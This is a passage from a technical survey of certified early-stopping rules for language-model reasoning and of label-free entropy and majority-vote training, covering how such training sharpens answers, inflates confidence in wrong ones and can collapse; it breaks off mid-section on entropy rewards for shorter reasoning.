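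A statistical test cannot make a weak signal useful. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tried confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight matching answers, using a 7-billion-parameter model on two hard benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, even the strictest thresholds stopped reasoning too early on many questions. On GPQA Diamond, failures became less common only when the savings were small. With such a signal, Learn-then-Test would probably select a threshold that rarely stops reasoning early.

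### Comparison with a fixed token budget

The simplest candidate is a static budget, which cuts every trace after the same number of tokens and asks for an answer once. Traces that finish sooner are unaffected. Dong and colleagues certified static budgets and a learned rule under the same limit, using fifteen combinations of four models and five benchmarks. They repeated each comparison over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves.

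The learned rule, LearnStop, probes for a provisional answer at up to 14 points in a trace. A logistic regression then combines eight features, including the length of the trace so far, the provisional answer's confidence and token entropy, and how long that answer has persisted. The regression is trained to predict whether stopping would give a wrong answer to a question that full reasoning would get right, rather than whether the provisional answer is correct. These targets differ when full reasoning also gets the question wrong, because stopping on a wrong answer then doesn't lower accuracy.

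| Limit on lost-correct risk | Average saving, static budget | Average saving, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| 10% | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| 15% | 48.3% | 50.6% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 59.2% |

At the 5% limit, LearnStop saved an average of 22.7% compared with full reasoning, but a static budget, which is a single well-chosen number, saved nearly as much. These averages combine large differences in both directions. With the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, LearnStop saved 10.4–17.0 percentage points more than the static budget. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, it saved 4.4–14.3 points less with all four models.

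Much of the static budget's advantage on MMLU-Pro came from questions that full reasoning got wrong, which made up 18–41% of the benchmark, depending on the model. The budget stopped reasoning on every such question that exceeded it, and this could not lose a correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, the budget saved under 5% because some correct answers appear very late, and a single budget has to be long enough to reach them.

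Rules based on a single signal did worse. Dong and colleagues certified four such rules together, based respectively on confidence, token entropy, jumps in confidence and repeated answers. In 13 of the 15 combinations, even the certified rule that used the least compute saved less than the static budget. Certifying four rules at once makes each test stricter, which accounts for some of the shortfall. Their main explanation is that a signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in wrong answers can meet a 5% limit only with a very cautious threshold. These results count against stopping on low entropy alone.

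Whether LearnStop or the static budget did better changed with the risk limit in 8 of the 15 combinations. It also depends on how the operator pays for probes. If the operator must pay for the whole trace again as input at each probe, at a quarter of the output price, the static budget did better than the 14-point LearnStop everywhere.

An operator who doesn't know which family of rules to use can certify both on the same questions, each at δ/2, and deploy the passing candidate that saves the most. This saved 23.7% on average at the 5% limit, slightly more than always using either family. But testing at δ/2 is stricter, which can reduce savings when labelled questions are scarce. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond, where only 99 questions were available for calibration, LearnStop alone saved 19.2%, while choosing between the two families saved 7.6%.

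### Thresholds don't transfer between tasks

The guarantee assumes that live questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by calibrating on one benchmark and using the result unchanged on another, with the same model. At a 5% limit, the static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 transfers. Their worst losses were 50.8% and 45.0% of all questions, respectively.

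Nearly all the failures occurred when the calibration task had shorter traces than the new task. In these transfers, the static budget exceeded the limit in 17 of 22 cases and LearnStop in 16. With Qwen3-8B, moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 lost over a fifth of the questions under either rule. Moving from long traces to short ones was mostly safe but wasteful. The static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with the 24.3% it would have saved if calibrated on the new task.

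Recalibrating on the new task brought the average risk under 5% in all 44 cases, even when LearnStop kept its old classifier. So an operator who moves to a new kind of question has to repeat the certification, but may not have to retrain anything.

In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to score each reasoning step. After each step at which the method doesn't stop the reasoning, it adjusts its scoring to give similar activations a lower score. The score therefore depends on earlier steps in the trace, which should help with repeated checks. They then apply Learn-then-Test to the whole procedure, including these adjustments, using 1,000 calibration questions.

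At a 10% limit, the method saved 67.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark outside its training and calibration data, compared with 24.8% for a classifier that doesn't adapt. The observed error rate stayed low, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover this result because it assumes that the calibration and live questions are alike.

### Conformal Thinking: when to stop and when to give up

A rule that waits for high confidence saves little computation on questions the model can't solve. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two thresholds. The system stops and returns its answer if confidence rises above the upper threshold, and stops without answering if confidence falls below the lower one.

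The lower threshold rises during the trace, so the model has to keep becoming more confident to be allowed to continue. After ω tokens of a budget of *B*, it is:

$$\lambda_-(\omega) = l + \frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega-sB)}}$$

Here *l* and *u* are the threshold's lowest and highest values, *s* sets where in the budget the rise is centred, and *c* sets how steep the rise is. With *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, for example, a model that has used half its budget must have confidence above 0.45.

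Each threshold has its own risk. For the upper threshold, it is the share of questions on which the system stops with a wrong answer. This includes questions that full reasoning would also get wrong, so the risk can be high even when stopping early adds no errors. For the lower threshold, the loss on a question is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the correct answer. If ten steps remain and only the last one gives the correct answer, the loss is 0.1, even though the user never gets that answer. The share of questions that lose a correct answer can therefore be larger than this risk.

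Wang and colleagues choose the upper threshold first and then the lower one, using Hoeffding's margin. Among the settings that pass, they take the one that wastes the least reasoning. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using 50 validation questions and 40 random splits. The test risk stayed below the target when they used the margin, whereas many of the thresholds chosen without it gave a test risk above the target.

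Fifty questions are too few for a strict error limit, though. Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is then 17 percentage points, so no threshold can pass at a limit below 17%, even with no errors on those questions.

How much the lower threshold helps depends on the share of unsolvable questions. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions in different proportions. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, the lower threshold added little to the savings. When at least half the questions were unsolvable, it clearly reduced the tokens needed for a given accuracy.

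The guarantee can fail when the thresholds are chosen one after the other. Suppose the system returns 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones with the upper threshold alone. If the lower threshold then makes it give up on 40 questions it would have answered correctly and none of the others, the share of wrong answers among those returned rises from 20% to 33%. Wang and colleagues expect this to happen only when the live questions are very different from the validation questions.

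Their own transfer tests look better than those of Dong and colleagues. When they moved thresholds between AIME and GPQA Diamond, the risk stayed below its target, although the lower threshold did badly when traces became longer. The wide margin may explain part of the difference, since it leaves much more room for the risk to rise before reaching the limit than the binomial test Dong and colleagues used.

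*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) also lets the system withhold an answer, but only after the reasoning has ended. It runs one trace under a hard token budget and uses the token probabilities of the completed answer to decide whether to submit it. The method limits the rate of wrong submissions on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. This guarantee is weaker than Learn-then-Test's, because the rate with one particular set may exceed the limit.

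### E-processes: a guarantee without calibration data

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid calibration questions altogether. An e-process works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, at each check, that the signal will be above its own recent trend. If φ is the amount by which the signal exceeds the trend and λ is the fraction of wealth staked, the wealth *E* changes as follows:

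$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,(1+\lambda_t\,\varphi_t)$$

The software stops when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 10 for an α of 0.1. For example, if the signal stays 0.3 above its trend and the gambler stakes half the current wealth each time, the wealth grows by 15% per check and reaches 10 after 17 checks. A second e-process tracks bets that the signal will fall and determines when the software gives up.

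If the signal has no tendency to exceed its trend, the bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This bound holds however often the software checks.

But this guarantee covers false alarms in the signal, not wrong answers. Lee and colleagues' best-performing signal was the number of matching provisional answers in a row. If a model keeps repeating the wrong answer 99, the signal rises, the gambler makes money and the software stops. The theorem doesn't count this as a false alarm, because the signal really did rise.

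In their results, stopping at an α of 0.1 lost the correct answer on 26% of all questions on average across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and an α of 0.01 lost it on 13%. At an α of 0.1, the loss ranged from 16% to 41% between combinations. The same α can be used on any model without recalibration, but the number of correct answers lost varies widely.

Lee and colleagues also derive a looser limit for signals that do drift upwards, which multiplies α by a constant measured on the data. For the stopping signal, this constant ranged from 158 to 1,118, so even at an α of 0.01 the limit on the chance of stopping is above 100% and gives no guarantee.

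The method may still be a good way to save tokens. Full reasoning averaged 73% accuracy. With about half as many tokens, the method averaged 57%, compared with 44% for the best version of Conformal Thinking. When neither method was allowed to give up on questions, the scores were 57% and 55%, so much of the advantage seems to come from how the two methods give up.

Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step to set a strict limit on wrong answers. An operator could, for example, use Learn-then-Test to test several values of α as candidate thresholds, counting each lost question as an error.

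### Choosing and re-checking a threshold

For an operator who wants a limit on lost answers, the evidence favours this procedure:

1. Choose the limit on lost-correct risk, and a δ of 5%.
2. Collect at least 200 labelled questions from real use. The minimum for a 5% limit is 59, or 72 when choosing between two families of rules and 90 for five.
3. Generate full traces with the live settings and save the probes, as in a replay audit.
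4. List static budgets in small steps, such as every 128 tokens up to 1,024 and every 256 after that. Add any stopping rules under consideration, each with its thresholds in a fixed order.
5. Test each family in order, with δ divided equally among the families.
6. Deploy the cheapest candidate that passes, at the prices the system actually pays.

Using more calibration questions usually increases savings. When Dong and colleagues recalibrated static budgets on a new task, savings were 13.9% with 100 questions, 19.1% with 200 and 23.8% with half of each benchmark's questions. A learned rule also needs a separate set of questions for training. With fifty training questions, LearnStop kept at least three quarters of its advantage in two of the seven combinations where it led, but less than half in four others.

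The limit applies to the average over all questions, so a 5% risk overall could mean 25% on one fifth of them and none on the rest. Thresholds transferred badly from short traces to long ones, so an operator who can identify which kinds of question produce long traces should certify a threshold for those questions separately.

After deployment, the operator can't count the losses from the live answers alone, because the model never finished those traces. The operator needs to let the model finish on a random sample of live questions, obtain the correct answers, and count the losses the stopping rule would have caused. With 200 audited questions and a 5% limit, four losses or fewer would pass the original test again. Sixteen or more would be strong evidence that the risk is above the limit. A count in between is inconclusive, but recalibrating is sensible if it is near the top of that range.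 A known change in the model, the prompt or the mix of questions is a reason to recalibrate without waiting for an audit.

Repeated audits have the same problem as repeated checks. If the true risk is exactly at the limit and each weekly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. An e-process suits this job because the audit supplies the losses directly. The gambler bets that the next audited question is lost, and the operator recalibrates if the gambler's wealth reaches 20. While the true risk stays at or below 5%, the chance of ever triggering a recalibration is at most 5%. If the stake multiplies the wealth by 1.95 for each lost question and by 0.95 for each other question, a rise in the true risk to 10% would typically trigger recalibration after about 150 audited questions.

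## Why training a model to lower its entropy can make it confidently wrong

A certified threshold applies to one version of a model, but developers keep training their models. Some training methods reward the model for being certain, or for giving the same answer repeatedly, without checking its answers against correct ones. Accuracy often rises, at least at first. But these methods also make the model more certain of its wrong answers, so low entropy becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

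### A worked example

Take 100 questions with two possible answers each. On every question, the model gives 70% probability to its leading answer and 30% to the other, and the leading answer is correct on 70 of the 100 questions. The model is therefore calibrated. One sampled answer per question gives an accuracy of:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

Now train the model to move probability towards its leading answer on every question, which researchers call sharpening:

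| Probability of the leading answer | Answer entropy | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a large majority vote | Confidence minus accuracy of the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 58% | 70% | 0 points |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 62% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 66% | 70% | 20 points |
| 100% | 0 bits | 70% | 70% | 30 points |

Full sharpening raises single-sample accuracy by 12 points without changing the model's leading answer to any question. The 70 questions where the second answer was wrong add 21 points to overall accuracy, and the 30 where it was right subtract 9. Sharpening doesn't improve accuracy for an operator who already took a majority vote over many samples.

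If the leading answer were correct on only 40 of the questions, sharpening would lower single-sample accuracy from 46% to 40%.

The change matters for any rule that relies on agreement between samples. Before training, five samples all agree on about 17 of the 100 questions, and about 5 of those shared answers are wrong. After full sharpening, they agree on all 100, and 30 of the answers are wrong.

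An operator with labelled questions could still learn that a unanimous answer from this model has a 70% chance of being right. But real models are more confident on some questions than on others, and sharpening can erase that difference. Suppose a model starts with 90% confidence on half the questions and 60% on the rest, and is calibrated on both halves. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.70. Full sharpening raises single-sample accuracy from 67% to 75%, but it also reduces the entropy of every question to zero. The AUROC falls to 0.5, and no conversion from entropy to probability can separate the two halves.

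### Which way a majority-vote reward pushes

Majority-vote training samples several answers to a question from the model and treats the most common one as correct. Each sample that matches it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average effect of one update for a question with two answers, A and B, and three samples. The model gives A a probability *p*, which depends on a raw score *z* through *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, each rewarded A raises *z* in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each rewarded B lowers it in proportion to *p*. Averaged over the three samples, the change is:

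| Samples | Probability | Change in *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | *p*³ | +(1 − *p*) |
| Two A, one B | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) | +⅔(1 − *p*) |
| One A, two B | 3*p*(1 − *p*)² | −⅔*p* |
| Three B | (1 − *p*)³ | −*p* |

To get the mean update, multiply each change by its probability and add. The two middle rows cancel, which leaves:

$$p^3(1-p) - p(1-p)^3 = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is never negative, so the direction of the update depends only on 2*p* − 1. The update favours whichever answer has more than half the probability. The mean update is 0.084 at *p* = 0.7 and −0.084 at *p* = 0.3. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If A is correct but has a probability of only 0.3, training pushes the model away from A as strongly as it would push towards A at 0.7. A reward for matching the known correct answer would instead give a mean update of *p*(1 − *p*), which always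 favours A when A is correct.

The choice of algorithm doesn't change this. GRPO, a common method that compares each sample's reward with the average of its group, multiplies the three-sample result by √2.

Taking more samples removes only some of the errors in the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may miss the model's most likely answer by chance, or that answer may be wrong. In the worked example, before training, a vote of three samples picks the wrong answer on 39% of questions, and a vote of nine on 34%. More samples can't bring this below 30%, because the model's most likely answer is wrong on 30 of the 100 questions, and a larger sample makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote on those questions.

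Wang and colleagues therefore try only to limit the damage from chance errors. Their method updates the model more cautiously on questions where the samples disagree, and it matched or beat the strongest comparison method in 24 of 30 tests. They don't try to correct cases where the most common answer is wrong, because identifying those generally requires outside information.

### How much accuracy improves

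The early results were striking. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, extended the older use of entropy minimization in classifiers to language models. They tried lowering token entropy directly on outputs sampled from the model, and using low entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning. They trained on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts, with these results for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models:

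| Training | Uses correct answers | Mathematics average | Programming average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Direct reduction of token entropy | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reward for agreeing with other samples | No | 40.7% | not applicable |
| Reward for a probable output | No | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Reward for low token entropy | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |

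On both kinds of task, the best method without labels came within a point of the best method with labels. But the researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop training, and a developer with no labelled questions would need another way to decide.

The method did much less for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its mathematics average rose from 19.6% to at most 20.5%, compared with 25.6% when RLOO used correct answers, and its score on the Minerva benchmark fell by more than 3 points. On a test of value judgements, where a Qwen model predicted one person's views from their earlier statements, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that entropy minimization helps only when the model is already fairly capable and its confidence correlates with correctness.

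They also lowered the entropy of the token probabilities during generation, without any training, by reducing the temperature until the entropy reached a target. This raised the same Llama model's average from 19.6% to 23.1%, a larger gain than entropy training produced.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, had more success with Llama. Their method, RENT, rewards low average token entropy. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 22.1% to 33.9% on AMC, a school mathematics competition, and from 20.6% to 33.2% on GPQA. They trained on the test questions, without the answers, except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set and where Llama gained only 0.2 points. Training on the test questions may explain part of the difference from Agarwal and colleagues' results. It also makes most of these gains weak evidence that the model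 would do better on new questions.

Some of the improvement also comes from answer format. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format raised the score to 52.8%, about a third of the gain, and so did random rewards. For Llama, the format reward gave 3.8 of RENT's 6.4 points.

### EMPO rewards agreement in meaning

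A reward for low token entropy also discourages harmless variety in wording. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, avoid this by rewarding low semantic entropy. Their method, EMPO, works like this:

1. Sample several outputs for one question.
2. Group the outputs whose final answers mean the same, ignoring the reasoning that led to them. Pattern-matching does this for mathematics, and a small language model does it for free text.
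3. Reward each output with the share of samples in its group.
4. Train the model to favour outputs with above-average rewards.

If seven of ten samples answer 109, two answer 99 and one answers 112, their rewards are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The average reward in a large sample is the sum of the squared answer probabilities. For the 70–30 model in the worked example, this is 0.58, the same as its single-sample accuracy. Average reward equals accuracy for any calibrated model, which helps explain why agreement can be a good substitute for correct answers at the start of training. After full sharpening, the average reward is 1 while accuracy is 0.7.

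Zhang and colleagues try to limit this problem by skipping questions whose entropy is very high or very low. High entropy suggests that no answer is reliable, and further training on low-entropy questions risks overconfidence. The lower limit stops training on a question once the model is confident enough, but it can't undo earlier training towards a wrong answer.

On five mathematics benchmarks, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 30.7% to 48.1%, slightly above the 46.8% reached by GRPO, which used correct answers in training. On MMLU-Pro, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO. Before this training, the model already scored 46.8% on MMLU-Pro when its prompt included five worked examples, so most of the improvement was possible without training.

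### What the gains consist of

These results fit sharpening better than learning new skills. When Zhang and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct, the trained model did better with a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds, the untrained model generally caught up and sometimes overtook it. Training had made correct solutions more likely, but the untrained model could already produce most of them.

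*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming from about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example. The new 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on data screened to exclude test questions, so the gains can't come from memorized benchmarks. One example is also too little to teach the model much mathematics, and the paper describes the effect as reshaping its probabilities.

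The size of the reported gains is less certain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards. In most of the seven, the starting model scored well below its official or standardized results, often because of the answer format, sampling temperature or output limit. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly.

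The starting scores above depend heavily on the test settings. Agarwal et al. and Zhang et al. both tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems, but reported starting scores of 43.8% and 64.8%. Their best entropy rewards raised these to 70.8% and 78.0%, gains of 27 and 13 points.

Qwen models also improve under rewards that carry no useful information. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.6 points on MATH-500 when rewarded for correct answers, 23.2 when rewarded for majority-vote answers, 21.2 when rewarded only for incorrect answers, and 15.8 when rewarded at random. A gain on this model is therefore weak evidence that a particular reward works. A developer comparing methods should include a random reward and a format reward, and test every version with the same prompt and answer-extraction software.

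### Accuracy rises and then falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove where sharpening leads if it continues. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They consider training that maximizes the majority-vote reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. If one round of this training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by *e*^(1/β):

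$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 70% would rise to 86%, 95% and 98% over three rounds. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority answer's probability approaches 1, while the relative probabilities of the traces leading to it stay the same.

The second assumption has to mean more than that the probability rises, since it could keep rising and still level off below 1. Real training also takes only a small step in each round. Under the three-sample update derived above, the probability still approaches 1, but the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. This is much slower than in the theorem, so the theorem predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

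He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Performance eventually declined under nearly all the settings they tried, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

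They compared five rewards, which failed in different ways:

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline |
| Token probabilities far from uniform (self-certainty) | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole output | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | Repetitive text |
| Low average token entropy, as in RENT | Repetitive text |

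The last three failures follow from the formulas. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole output, so a short answer scores well. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding it improves a score averaged over tokens. Neither shortening the answer nor repeating text makes it more accurate. The two slower failures show that a better-designed reward can postpone the decline, but He and colleagues found no reward that prevented it on the full dataset.

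Whether training collapses also depends on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed within about 200. A version of the Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs stayed stable throughout the test.

### Individual questions behind the average

To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward based on the probability of its outputs. On 22 of them, training didn't change whether the model's greedy answer was right and only made the model more certain of it. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. In the two corrected cases, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer wasn't, so training amplified a preference that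 already favored the correct answer.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked how three models did on every problem during majority-vote training. Across the models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were already solvable and stayed so. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse at 21.6%.

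The damage was greatest in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet 53.8% of the problems counted as degraded and 0.2% as learned. Both results can be true only if the model still solved many of the degraded problems some of the time, or if the accuracy comes from a different point in training. For Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems degraded. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could miss this difference between the models.

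Among the Llama problems that ended up degraded or were always wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the last third. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that the majority answer never changes. The update for a single question doesn't explain the change on its own, because on average it strengthens a correct answer that leads. Chance can change the result of a close vote, and training on one question can also change the model's answers to others.

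Lin and colleagues found that majority answers changed frequently at first and then settled, often on a wrong answer, before accuracy visibly fell. Their method reduces the reward while a question's majority answer is changing, gives some reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested answer becomes dominant. It cut the share of degraded problems for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method can slow the move to a wrong consensus, but without correct answers to check against, it can't detect that the consensus is wrong.

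### Training on wrong majority votes can still help

Training a model on its own majority answers can improve its accuracy on other questions, even when those answers are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on these problems, using majority votes of eight samples. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct and agreement among the samples was still increasing, so the model was becoming certain of wrong answers on these problems. Yet its accuracy on two competition benchmarks improved.

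Sharpening may explain this. If training makes the model generally more decisive, it will gain accuracy on other questions where its leading answer is already right. In a smaller test, the model went from wrong to right on two unseen problems after training on single problems whose high-reward samples were mostly wrong. The gains from incorrect and random rewards suggest that better formatting or a more suitable style of reasoning may also contribute. The result doesn't mean that wrong votes are harmless, because the model's answers to the training questions did not improve.

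Training was also more stable on small sets of problems. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model kept its accuracy with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, its accuracy collapsed as the reward rose. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024.

Their explanation is that a small set changes the model's behaviour mainly on the questions it contains. By one measure, the output probabilities had moved about twice as far after 600 steps with 512 problems as with 32. They therefore suggest limiting these rewards to small, specific sets of questions. That protects general accuracy, but a model trained on its own test questions can still become certain of wrong answers to them.

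### Why many questions can collapse to one answer

In the most extreme failures, the model gives the same answer to every question. Sharpening each question separately wouldn't cause this, because different questions have different leading answers. Ding explains it by the parameters that questions share. In Ding's model, the score for question *i* is:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here *u*ᵢ is specific to one question, *v* affects all questions in the same direction, and λ is the strength of that shared effect. In a language model, *v* could be a preference for a particular number or a short answer.

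Suppose half the questions lean towards A and half towards B, equally strongly. Their pushes on *v* cancel. Now let chance move every score slightly towards A. With the update *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), the pushes become:

| Starting confidence | After a small shift towards A | Push from A questions | Push from B questions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | A questions at 75%, B questions at 64% | +0.094 | −0.066 | about +0.03 |
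| 90% | A questions at 92%, B questions at 88% | +0.062 | −0.082 | about −0.02 |

At 70% confidence, the shift strengthens the push towards A and weakens the push towards B, so the bias grows. At 90%, the model is already nearly certain on the A questions, so the push towards A weakens while the push towards B strengthens, and the bias shrinks. The boundary is at about 79%, where the update is largest.

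Whether a growing bias takes over depends on how long the questions stay below that boundary. With *N* questions, each individual parameter gets only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets a signal from every question. Doubling the number of questions doubles the time each one takes to become confident, but the shared bias grows just as fast as before. It therefore has longer to grow, and eventually it can reverse the answers of every question that leaned the other way. The critical number of questions is approximately:

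$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left(F^{*}/F_0\right)}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial chance bias, *F*₀ is the mean update at the starting confidence, and *F*\* is the maximum mean update, 0.096.

In simulations of this model, collapse became likely once λ²*N* ln(*F*\*/*F*₀) reached about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, this threshold corresponds to about 500 questions, close to the 536 observed. At a starting confidence of 70%, it corresponds to about 1,900 questions, and above 79% the simulated models never collapsed. In the runs that did collapse, the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

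### The test on a small Transformer

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The model was trained briefly on correct answers, then on the majority vote of three sampled answers.

The clearest evidence that the shared effect was a cause of collapse in this network comes from removing it. One version of the network calculated a score, swapped the two halves of the input, calculated a second score and subtracted it from the first. Any bias that raised all scores equally cancelled out, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned and became more frequent as the bias got stronger.

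The ordinary version also collapsed more often when it was trained on more questions or started with higher entropy. Both patterns match what He and colleagues saw in language models.

The numerical predictions were less successful. Using measurements of the network before majority-vote training, Ding predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in each setting. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. They ranked the settings by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but underestimated how often collapse occurred. In one setting where, according to the theory, the shared bias could not grow, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason is that the theory treats how strongly questions affect one another as fixed, but training changed this in some networks.

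Ding also tested a remedy that rewards the network for using both answers equally often across questions. It prevented collapse to one answer, but accuracy still fell to the level of guessing. The network ended up confident in a balanced mix of answers unrelated to the sums, so varied answers don't prove that training is going well.

Ding didn't test a pretrained language model. Ding's theory could plausibly explain why He and colleagues' training was stable with 128 problems and failed with 512, but nobody has yet measured the shared effect in their model or shown that it predicts those numbers.

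### Overconfidence in a language model

Most of these experiments track accuracy and reward, which show overconfidence only indirectly. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked at confidence more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answers, added a term that pushed token entropy up or down, and then compared the average token log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses.

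Ordinary training made both kinds of response more probable and narrowed the gap between them, so probability became less useful for telling them apart. Pushing entropy down strengthened this effect, and pushing it up weakened it. The experiment measured the probabilities of whole responses, not the calibration of final answers. But because the researchers varied only the entropy term, it is fairly good evidence that the push towards low entropy contributes to overconfidence.

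Lower entropy also wasn't necessary for higher accuracy. In another run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the term to keep token entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and ended higher than in ordinary training, where entropy collapsed.

### Checking a model after this kind of training

A developer can detect most of these problems by running the basic test of answer entropy before and after training, on labelled questions that the training didn't include. A lower AUROC, or a larger share of unanimous answers that are wrong, means that low entropy has become weaker evidence. The same samples allow three further checks:

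1. Compare single-sample accuracy with majority-vote accuracy. If only the first has risen, the training has mostly sharpened existing answers.
2. List the questions whose accuracy fell, even if the average rose.
3. Count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions.

The last check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer can run it throughout training. The others are worth repeating regularly, because accuracy can fall while the reward is still rising. After training, the developer needs fresh labelled questions to recertify any early-stopping threshold, since far more wrong answers may pass the old one.

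## Training for shorter reasoning and calibrated confidence

Training without labels goes wrong because it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. A developer with the correct answers to the training questions can reward certainty only when the answer is right, or reward the model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Researchers have used the first approach mainly to shorten reasoning and the second to calibrate confidence.

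### Three entropy rewards for shorter traces

If all the samples for a question are correct, a plain correctness reward gives them the same score, so GRPO doesn't favor the shorter ones. Three methods use token entropy to distinguish between them.

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, found that higher average token entropy goes with longer responses, and that entropy is higher in the reasoning trace than in the final answer. They also deleted the highest-entropy tokens from finished traces and had the model answer from what was left. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy held up when they kept 60% or 80% of the tokens, but fell sharply at 40% or less. Their reward for a correct answer is:

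$$R = s - \max\left(0,\ \bar H_{\text{trace}} - \alpha\,\bar H_{\text{answer}}\right)$$

Here *s* is a base score of at most 1, and the other two terms are the average token entropies of the trace and the final answer. With α = 1, the setting the researchers recommend, a trace average of 0.5 nats and an answer average of 0.2 nats reduce the reward by 0.3. A wrong answer gets a small fixed score. Setting α to zero, so that only the trace's entropy counted, lowered accuracy.

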